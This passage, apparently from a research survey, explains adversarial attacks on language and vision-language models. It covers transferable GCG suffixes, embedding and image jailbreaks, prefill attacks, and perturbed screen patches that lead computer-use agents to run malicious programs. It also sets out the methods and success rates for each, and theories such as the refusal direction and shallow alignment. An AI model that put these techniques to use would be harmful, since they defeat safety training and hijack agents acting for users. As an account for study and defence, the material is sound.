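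Longer optimisation did not always help. In one run, transfer to commercial models improved for the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the open models did not rise. The suffix was apparently overfitting to the open models.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the transfer. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* reports that suffixes that worked well on Vicuna 7B were much less successful on other models. Chao and colleagues' suffixes transferred well to GPT-3.5 but rarely to GPT-4. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports generating 100 suffixes and finding one that worked on a wide range of requests to a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The researchers had hoped to study more, but had difficulty finding suffixes that worked across both requests and models.

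*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, also from 2024, claims the opposite, that a GCG suffix is inherently universal and transferable even if the search used one model and one request. Part of the disagreement may be about which suffixes to count. A typical suffix can transfer badly while the best of a hundred transfers well, and an attacker needs only the best. In Zou and colleagues' results, having four suffixes to try instead of one nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5.

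Researchers have since looked for ways to predict which suffixes will transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most influential factor was how strongly a suffix pushed a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with refusal. Requests more closely aligned with refusal were also harder to jailbreak with a transferred suffix.

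The most recent transfer rates are much lower than those of 2023. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), researchers used GCG to build prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven others, counting only cases in which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. The injections succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, including 24% to 30% on the far larger Qwen3-235B. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash for injections optimised to work on many tasks.

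Prompt injection is a different task from answering a harmful question, so these percentages aren't directly comparable to the earlier ones. They suggest that by 2025, suffixes from an unrelated open model worked poorly against a leading commercial one. A company that releases a small model and keeps a larger, related model private may have more reason to worry.

### Attacks on continuous embeddings

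The search takes a lot of compute because it has to end with real tokens. An attacker who holds the weights can avoid that requirement by feeding the model arbitrary vectors in place of token embeddings. The attacker can then adjust the vectors at all positions at once, in small steps, as in an image attack. Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively trivial to build.

Embedding attacks are less useful outside the laboratory. The optimised vectors usually match no token, so an attacker cannot type them into a chat window, and public services rarely accept embeddings directly. An attacker who has the weights could retrain the model instead. But when every text attack has failed, researchers can use an embedding attack to check quickly whether the model can still produce harmful output. Models that accept images give outsiders some of the same freedom, because image vectors reach the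 language model without passing through the vocabulary.

A compromise is to let the numbers vary during the search and convert them to tokens along the way. Each position holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model reads the average of their embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. GBDA worked on a similar principle. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, update each probability p(v) with the rule

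new p(v) = p(v) · exp(−η · g(v)) / Z

Here g(v) is the gradient for token v, η is the step size, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, their gradients are −1 and +1, and η is 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The rule never produces a negative value, so it does not need the more complicated projection that an earlier version of projected gradient descent for tokens used.

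After every step, the program takes the most probable token at each position and measures the loss of that text. This conversion can undo the progress, because a mixture of two tokens may work when neither does alone. Biswas and colleagues therefore penalise mixtures, which gradually pushes each position towards a single token.

The researchers report that their method succeeded more often than GCG and two continuous methods on five open models, with less computation. Four of the models dated from 2023 and one from 2024. The researchers had to write their own version of one rival method because its designers had not released the code. Their proof that the method converges does not cover the variant they ran, which adds Adam, a standard optimiser.

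### Newer searches and what a failure means

Researchers have also recently questioned parts of GCG that had been taken for granted, such as the position of the tokens. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) adapts GCG to place them before the request instead of after it, and also tests tokens optimised for one position in the other.

Another is the fixed opening that the model has to produce. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, argue that it excludes many replies with the same meaning, so the search gets stuck more easily. They also blame the unreadable text for poor transfer. Their program accepts any reply that amounts to compliance, and extends the prompt a few tokens at a time while keeping it fluent. They report an average success rate of 99.7% on 26 open models. If others can reproduce this result, it would be due more to the prompt's meaning than to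 following a gradient towards one particular sentence.

Such figures are hard to compare because each group picks its own models, requests and judge. When Boreiko and colleagues ran attacks through a common test, a template combined with random search, which uses no gradients, succeeded about three times as often as GCG. Testing those models only with GCG would have made them look much safer than they were.

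Image researchers could more safely treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness, because Mądry and colleagues had found that projected gradient descent reached similar losses from many starting points. GCG has not shown the same consistency. On the same model, its results varied greatly with which positions it searched and how many requests it optimised for. When GCG fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have missed a suffix that would have worked.

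## Perturbed images against models that read images

Text attacks take so much computation because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps. Many chat models also accept images, and an attacker can again make small changes to the pixel values.

### How an image reaches the language model

Carlini and colleagues describe the design that most open models of 2023 shared:

1. A vision encoder, a network trained beforehand on pictures, turns the pixel values into a list of numbers.
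2. A smaller network, the projection, converts those numbers into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings.
3. The language model reads these vectors, called image tokens, together with the user's text and writes an answer.

Every stage of a model that reads images is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how each pixel value affects the loss and run projected gradient descent as they would against a classifier.

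*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares how many possible inputs an attacker can choose from with images and with text. In MiniGPT-4, a 224 × 224 pixel picture takes up 32 image tokens. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ such pictures, but at most 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000.

Attackers can still pursue the old goal of making a model misidentify an object. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), researchers with full access to a model's vision encoder altered a picture of a military tank so that the model described an ambulance.

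### One picture for many requests

Carlini and colleagues' image attacks had succeeded every time, but each aimed at a particular harmful phrase. Qi and colleagues wanted one picture that would weaken refusals in general. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity, then ran 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent to find a picture that made MiniGPT-4 likely to write them. A user could then send that picture with any request.

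Three versions started from a photograph of a panda and stayed within an L∞ limit of 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255. A fourth started from random noise and had no limit. The researchers tried each with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers per request and read the answers themselves. These are the success rates:

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
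|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Limit of 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Limit of 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Limit of 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Text attack, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The effect extended well beyond the 66 sentences, to requests about crime and disinformation. Qi and colleagues compare this with prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising its input rather than its weights. But MiniGPT-4's refusals were already weak. It complied with about half of the requests about violence even when given an ordinary picture of a panda.

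The text attack minimised the same loss with about 12 times the computation and still did worse than most of the adversarial images. It used AutoPrompt's search method, which GCG soon surpassed, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Qi and colleagues cautioned that better text searches might narrow the gap.

The distance limit mattered less than one might expect, and in two of the four categories the picture limited to 32/255 did better than the one with no limit. A user attempting a jailbreak has no reason to respect the limit, and Qi and colleagues pointed out that the small bounds assumed by many defences no longer apply. Researchers still use the same limits. For example, *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) tests all three, along with an unlimited setting. The limits look more like a convention than a description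 of an attacker.

### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

Jailbreak pictures matter most if they also work on models whose weights are private. Qi and colleagues found that their pictures had some effect on other models. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, LLaVA produced it 9.2% of the time without an attack and 17.9% of the time with a picture built to attack MiniGPT-4. For each pair of models, the researchers reported the result for the best of their four pictures. Getting a model to produce more toxic text is also easier than getting it to give a useful answer to a harmful request.

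Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) pursued the harder goal in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models. They optimised images against 30 models one at a time, and against three groups of eight. Every image jailbroke every model it was optimised against. Jailbreaking a single model took fewer than 500 gradient steps, and jailbreaking a group of eight took about as many. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

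The researchers then looked for transfer between near-copies, using Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the answers were:

- When two models started from identical weights and one had extra training data, the picture raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.
- When developers kept training the attacked model, the picture gradually stopped working. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
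- When developers trained the projection by itself before training the rest, the picture did not transfer at all, although the models had started out identical.
- A picture built on eight near-copies worked almost as well as a direct attack, except on the model whose projection had been trained separately.

This suggests that transfer depends on how the projection feeds pictures into the language model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that this is because all these models learned from text and so interpret a string of words in much the same way, whereas an image token is closer to a direct change in one model's internal activity. In support, the paper reports that GCG suffixes built for the same family of models that Schaeffer and colleagues had used did transfer.

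Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the attacker also had too much freedom. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, while the number of possible 512 × 512 images has almost two million digits. With so many options, a search can easily find an image that exploits a peculiarity of one model. If they were right, restricting the search should improve transfer.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, found that it did. Their method, UltraBreak, builds one picture on one small open model:

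1. At every step, rotate, resize and move the picture at random, so that only patterns that survive this treatment help.
2. Penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.
3. Reward answers whose meaning is close to compliance, instead of one exact wording.

The average success rate for a standard set of harmful requests rose from 6.0% to 52.2% on five other open models. With milder requests, the rate on commercial models rose from 26% to 39% for GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% for Claude 3 Haiku. These results show that such pictures can transfer, but the gains on commercial models were modest, and those models were small or old.

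Some of UltraBreak's success came from its text, which rewords each request and tells the model how to begin its answer. On LLaVA, the text alone succeeded 91.2% of the time, and adding the picture raised this by less than two percentage points. On Qwen2.5-VL, the text alone succeeded 0.4% of the time, and adding the picture raised this to 35.8%.

UltraBreak restricts the form of the pattern but sets no distance limit. The resulting patterns looked like letters. Cui and colleagues think this resemblance helps the attack transfer between models, because models of every family learn to read text in pictures.

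An attacker can also write text directly into the picture. FigStep, an older method, puts an unfinished list into a picture and asks the model to complete it. On another set of requests, FigStep succeeded 66.5% of the time on the same five models, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak and 40.6% for the plain requests. It did better than UltraBreak on two of the five. FigStep needs a new picture for each request, but making one requires no gradients or substitute model. A user attempting a jailbreak can therefore get most of UltraBreak's success with plain text in a picture and very little effort.

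### Images planted where an agent will see them

Some agents operate a computer for their user by taking screenshots and deciding where to click or what to type. A stranger who wants to hijack one has a reason to hide the attack, because the user may be looking at the same screen. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, altered a desktop background and a picture in a social media post so that an agent would run a malicious program on seeing them. They worked under several restrictions:

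- The attacker controls one patch, about a seventh of the screen.
- Pixel values change in whole steps, within an L∞ limit.
- The change has to survive when the agent resizes the screenshot.
- The program that labels buttons and other elements for the agent must produce the same labels as before.

Aichberger and colleagues used projected gradient descent to make an agent built on Llama 3.2 Vision write an entire program of 33 or 52 tokens. A patch built for one task and one screenshot always worked on that pair. With other tasks on the same screenshot, it worked between 31% and 100% of the time, and on a different screenshot it never worked. They therefore optimised new patches across 12 tasks and 12 screenshots at once, which took at least 20,000 steps instead of at most 3,000. An attack counted only if the agent reproduced the program exactly:

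| Test of the new patches | Agent always picks the most probable token | Agent samples tokens at random |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks and screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| New labelling program as well | 40–98% | 24–71% |

Another patch, built using three Llama models together, worked on all three at least nine times out of ten. It failed on a fourth, the version of the largest model without instruction tuning. This means Schaeffer and colleagues' finding holds for agents too, and an attacker has to know which models people's agents run.

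An attack can get a model to write a command and still fail to have the intended effect on the computer. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed optimised patches from the screenshot through the model's output and the software that interprets it to the effect on the computer. Across 600 cases, the patches met the first of three measures of success 84.5% of the time, but only 20.3% succeeded from end to end.

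An attacker can also mislead the agent about what a picture shows. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) introduced 200 tasks that test whether an image or text on a web page can divert an agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), imperceptible changes to under 5% of a page's pixels succeeded 67% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues explain that these image attacks fooled the model that writes captions for the agent, much as earlier attacks fooled classifiers.

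The boundary of the patch is a real constraint, since someone who posts a picture on a website controls only that picture. *MIRAGE* (2026) builds its threat model on this boundary and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. The limit on pixel values is harder to justify. The user has never seen the original picture, so the attacker can choose any picture that looks ordinary, including one busy enough to hide large changes. A small limit does help keep the labelling program's output the same, and in Aichberger and colleagues' experiments the labels never changed.

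Here too, plain text is a strong alternative to perturbation. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested 306 cases in which web pages contained malicious visual instructions. The instructions succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% against agents that control only a browser. An attacker can write them without access to any model's weights. Aichberger and colleagues argue, however, that filters are getting better at catching text, while perturbed images remain hard to detect. An invisible perturbation is therefore worth the effort only if someone is checking for text and the attacker knows the model. Those conditions come closer to requiring an invisible perturbation than any case the critics found in 2018.

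### Artists who perturb their own work

In cloaking, a person perturbs an image to protect it. Someone can copy an artist's style by training an image generator on the artist's pictures. Before publishing a picture x, the artist can add a change δ, chosen so that x + δ still looks like x but a vision encoder maps it near something else. The generator then learns the wrong features. *Glaze* (2023) introduced the best-known tool of this kind, which artists had downloaded more than 740,000 times by June 2023.

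The distance limit describes a real constraint here, because the artist wants the public to see the original picture, not a damaged one. The Lp norm is only one way to express this constraint. Plain text could not replace the perturbation, because a generator in training doesn't follow instructions written on a painting, and the writing would spoil the picture.

Cloaking nevertheless failed against a simple countermeasure. In noisy upscaling, the copyist adds random noise to the cloaked picture and has another model reconstruct a clean, sharp version. The noise masks the artist's pattern, and the reconstruction replaces both with ordinary detail. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), researchers showed this in a user study, and when Glaze 2.0 came out, they repeated some of the experiments at its highest setting. Glaze 2.0 left more visible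 marks on the pictures but gave no better protection. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which they claimed was more resistant to such attacks.

Procedures of this kind can remove an attacker's perturbation as well as an artist's. Qi and colleagues had used a similar one, called DiffPure, to defend a model against jailbreak pictures. For their picture with no limit on the size of the perturbation, it reduced the share of toxic answers from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the level without an attack.

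Newer tools have not solved the problem. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) presents a program that cleans protected pictures and reports that it restored style copying for three artists' works cloaked within 8/255. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) describes a cloak for photographs of faces that survives light processing, such as JPEG compression, better than earlier ones. But none of the cloaks tested in that paper, including the new one, kept its protection under noisy upscaling.

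Artists are at a disadvantage because a published picture stays as it is, while a copyist can wait for a better way to remove the cloak. Glaze's designers warned users that it was not a permanent solution, that future attacks might defeat it, and that copyists could use older works published without a cloak. In their own tests, a weaker opponent repeatedly smoothed the pixels and failed to remove the protection.

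Other tools try to deter copying or make it detectable rather than prevent it. *Nightshade* (2023) describes altered pictures that corrupt what a generator learns about a subject, to discourage companies from collecting pictures without permission. It argues that even a company able to detect the altered pictures would have to leave them out, which is what the artist wanted. That argument weakens if the company can clean the pictures instead. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a program that estimates the pattern Glaze or Nightshade has added and subtracts it. *FeatMark* (2026) uses a cloak to carry a hidden watermark into any model trained on the pictures, so that the artist can later look for evidence of copying.

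## Explanations of adversarial examples, tested on jailbreaks

Small changes to a picture can fool a classifier, jailbreak a chat model or mislead an image generator. Since 2014, image researchers have offered several explanations for why networks are so sensitive. Researchers who study language models have added their own, mostly by looking at what happens inside a model when it refuses a request.

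An explanation from image research would be useful for jailbreaks if it could account for three facts:

- Unreadable suffixes work, although they mean nothing to a person.
- Some attacks built on one model also work on others.
- People can jailbreak models in plain language.

Researchers have good reason to believe an explanation if they change the supposed cause and the model's vulnerability changes with it. Merely observing that the two rise and fall together is weaker evidence, because something else may be causing both.

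### Many small changes that add up

Researchers initially guessed that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a model reads the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and that the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every change push the output the same way:

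3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6

With random signs, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is

√3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 0.17

The aligned perturbation has about 55 times the effect of noise of the same size. If the picture had four times as many values, the effect of the perturbation would be four times as large, but the effect of the noise would only double. This would explain why random noise did so little damage in the 2013 experiments while a search for the right direction succeeded every time.

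Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, though the networks as a whole aren't linear. The fast gradient sign method assumes linearity, so its success is evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a very different design, an RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to a pattern it has learned. Under attack, it misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those wrong answers. A standard deep network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. RBF networks were not a practical replacement, because they generalised poorly.

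Linearity may also explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, the same perturbation will align with the weights of all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and gave the altered digits to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the deep network were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

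They also ruled out the idea that adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. They combined twelve networks trained from different random starting points, and the group still misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack targeted all twelve and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

Another result from Goodfellow and colleagues more closely resembles the unreadable suffixes. When they fed random noise to a deep network trained on digits, it gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98% of the images. A linear model's output grows as an input moves away from the training data, so the model can be very confident about meaningless inputs.

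### Rare errors that are close to everything

A different explanation starts from the errors that even a very accurate model makes. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial task with a known right answer. Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model had to decide which sphere the point was on.

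They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran projected gradient descent from points on the inner sphere and moved each result back onto that sphere, so its correct label never changed. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

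The researchers proved that something like this has to happen on the spheres if a model makes a small but fixed share of errors. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10. With an error rate 10,000 times lower, at one in a million, the distance is only about twice as large, at 4.75 / 22.4, or 0.21.

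Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if a model's errors are all gathered around one pole and cover only 1% of the surface, they reach almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are.

The proof applies to any model that makes some errors, but a simpler network learned the spheres perfectly when it had enough data. Real pictures also leave much more room for robustness than the spheres do. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone doesn't explain why real classifiers are so fragile.

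There is no equivalent theorem for jailbreaks, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between requests and nobody can say what share of all possible requests a model handles wrongly. The spheres are still a useful warning that a model can pass a test with millions of random inputs and fail as soon as someone searches for its errors.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a feature. For a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties of a feature f:

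- It is useful if it agrees with the label on average: E[y · f(x)] > 0.
- It is robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted change: E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum is over all permitted δ.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse that relationship. An attacker who does this changes real evidence about the label, although people never notice that evidence.

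To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new class for it, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier label the picture "cat".
3. Save the picture with the label "cat". To a person, it is a mislabelled dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new classifier on the result.
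5. Test the new classifier on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose each new class at random. In the other, the old class determined the new one, so that every dog might become a cat. These are the accuracies on unaltered pictures, for CIFAR-10 and a simplified form of ImageNet:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
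| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a classifier that learned from the visible content would call every dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The perturbations must have contained information that also helps classify ordinary pictures.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with considerable robustness. In both experiments, changing the data changed the classifier's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

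The explanation also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original attack transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these pictures, though this is only a correlation across five designs.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected several replies that August. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He calculated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new classes were random. The objection is weaker when the old class determines the new one, because the robust features in each picture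 then point strongly to the wrong answer.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that came from faults in one classifier rather than features of the data. These examples did not transfer to other classifiers, and a classifier trained on them did not learn to label ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that non-robust features are not the only cause of vulnerability, but argued that the result supported their explanation, which predicts that perturbations without shared features will not transfer.

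*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) continues the dispute. It notes that the relabelling method extracts its features from classifiers trained on labelled pictures, and questions whether those features are useful more generally.

### Concepts that share space

Ilyas and colleagues identified a cause in the data but did not describe how a network stores its features. Superposition is a proposed explanation of how it does. The activity of one layer of a network is a list of n numbers, and researchers often treat a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of such lists. That space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but networks seem to represent many more concepts by using directions that overlap slightly.

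The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated directions. If the attacker activates each of those by 0.1, the reading for "cat" rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but superposition also predicts which directions an attack will use.

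In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) revived this idea from 2022 work on toy models. Their toy network had to store 100 features in 20 numbers and reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. As superposition increased, the network generally became more vulnerable. When they made the networks more robust through adversarial training, superposition fell, so the effect ran in both directions.

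Vulnerability did not match the amount of superposition exactly. It dropped temporarily when features settled into opposite pairs, and networks with equal amounts of superposition could differ in robustness. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet18, an image classifier. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to break internal activity down into separate features. The autoencoder worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. In the last of the four stages the researchers studied, about 126 features were active on an ordinary picture, compared with 351 on pictures altered with projected gradient descent.

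Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In their toy task, a network had to compress evidence for k classes into m numbers and pick the class with the most evidence. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between classes and compared it with the one that projected gradient descent found. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When m equalled k, so that the classes did not have to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

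They then varied how the classes' evidence occurred together in the training data. With independent data, each network arranged its classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of inputs tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When a pattern linked all the classes, networks trained from different starting points arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from real pictures is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced image classifiers to pass their information through a narrow layer, and measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer held only two numbers, but the network then classified only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.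 The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them.

A language model should have plenty of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a list of 4,096 numbers. But neither they nor Gorton and Lewis tested a language model.

### A direction for refusal

Researchers who study refusals also look for directions in a model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, from 2024, is the best-known example. Andy Arditi and his co-authors recorded the activity of open chat models as they read harmful requests and harmless ones. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction r, which they scaled to length 1. They could then remove that direction from any internal activity h:

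h′ = h − (h · r) r

For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), which removes the component along r and leaves the rest unchanged. When the researchers removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This is much better evidence that the direction causes refusals than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and could both reduce and induce refusals.

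This finding doesn't show that every jailbreak works by weakening this direction, or explain why a particular string or story would weaken it. Researchers have to examine the jailbreaks themselves to learn that.

### The first few words of an answer

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers proposed another explanation, which they called shallow safety alignment. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. If the answer opens with a refusal, the model will most likely continue to refuse. If an attacker gets the model past those first tokens, the rest of the answer is much closer to what a model without safety training would write.

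This would explain why GCG can succeed by making an agreeable opening likely, without specifying the harmful answer that follows. It also predicts that an attacker who can write the opening directly won't need a search. In this attack, called the prefill jailbreak, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests how those supplied words take effect. A language model uses a step called attention to draw information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. When the researchers blocked early attention from the model's continuation to the supplied words, the refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. The rate was 1% in a control that removed a similar amount of attention elsewhere. Blocking late attention had no effect.

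The supplied words therefore work partly through early attention, but the model still failed to refuse about three-quarters of the time with that route blocked. The study also complicates the idea of a single refusal direction, because changing the model's full internal state restored refusals effectively and changing a single direction did not. A direction that can turn refusal off may not be enough to turn it back on after the answer has begun.

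### Why unreadable suffixes work

All the explanations from image research allow for attacks that look meaningless. In the linearity and superposition explanations, many weak, unrelated effects can add up, and non-robust features are by definition patterns that people cannot see. In that sense, a jailbreak suffix resembles the noise-like pattern that an attack adds to an image.

An attacker who perturbs a picture can nudge thousands of values independently, each in the best direction. A 20-token suffix for Llama 3 8B has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 embedding values, but the attacker can only choose from a fixed list of embeddings at each position. Linearity is therefore a much better explanation for the easy success of attacks on images and continuous embeddings than for the success of suffixes.

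The refusal direction provides more specific evidence. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that how well a suffix transfers is correlated with how strongly it pushes a model away from refusal. Something else could explain that correlation, but the researchers also used their findings to build stronger attacks, which is harder to attribute to another cause.

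Suffixes may work by capturing the model's attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) argues that suffixes that work on many requests draw an unusually large share of it. Jin, Wang and colleagues also explain suffixes through attention in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (2025), but they tested only 50 prompts on two small models.

Another proposal is that suffixes are features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, meaning patterns that also carry useful information in ordinary text. Researchers could test this by adapting that group's relabelling experiment. They would train a new model only on text whose suffixes predict how the answer should look, then check whether it had learned anything useful about ordinary requests. If it had, the suffixes would carry useful information and not only reflect the faults of one model.

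### Why some attacks transfer

The explanations from image research are most similar in their predictions about transfer. They attribute it variously to shared weights, shared non-robust features or a shared arrangement of concepts, but all imply that an attack should transfer between two models to the extent that the models represent inputs in the same way.

Results on language models broadly fit this prediction. Suffixes and prompt injections transferred best between related models, such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5 or members of the Qwen family. But these comparisons are between finished products, which differ in their safety training and filters as well as in their internal representations.

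The prediction needs refining, because Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models that shared a language model but fed images into it differently. Attacks seem to transfer only when the models are similar at the point where the attack acts. Stevinson and colleagues' results on toy networks fit this, since attacks transferred when the layer under attack was arranged the same way in both networks.

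For some models, jailbreak transfer also depends on how closely the request aligns with the refusal direction. Image research could not have predicted this, because image classifiers have no equivalent of a request that a model refuses especially strongly.

### Why plain language works

Explanations of adversarial images are weakest for jailbreaks that use role-play. Linearity, geometry and superposition describe how a network can give an answer that seems absurd to a person looking at the same input. But when a user asks a chat model to play a character without rules, the model can understand the request as a person would and still comply.

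The idea of non-robust features has a looser parallel in jailbreaks. Models often rely on superficial patterns that predict the right answer in training but not when the inputs change. Refusal training may teach a model to react to wording that usually goes with harmful requests, so that putting a request in the past tense removes the cue without making the request harmless. This is close to mismatched generalisation, one of the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. But people can see the change of tense, so the parallel leaves out the part of the original theory about patterns invisible to people. It also doesn't cover the other cause, competing objectives, in which another objective outweighs the model's training to refuse.

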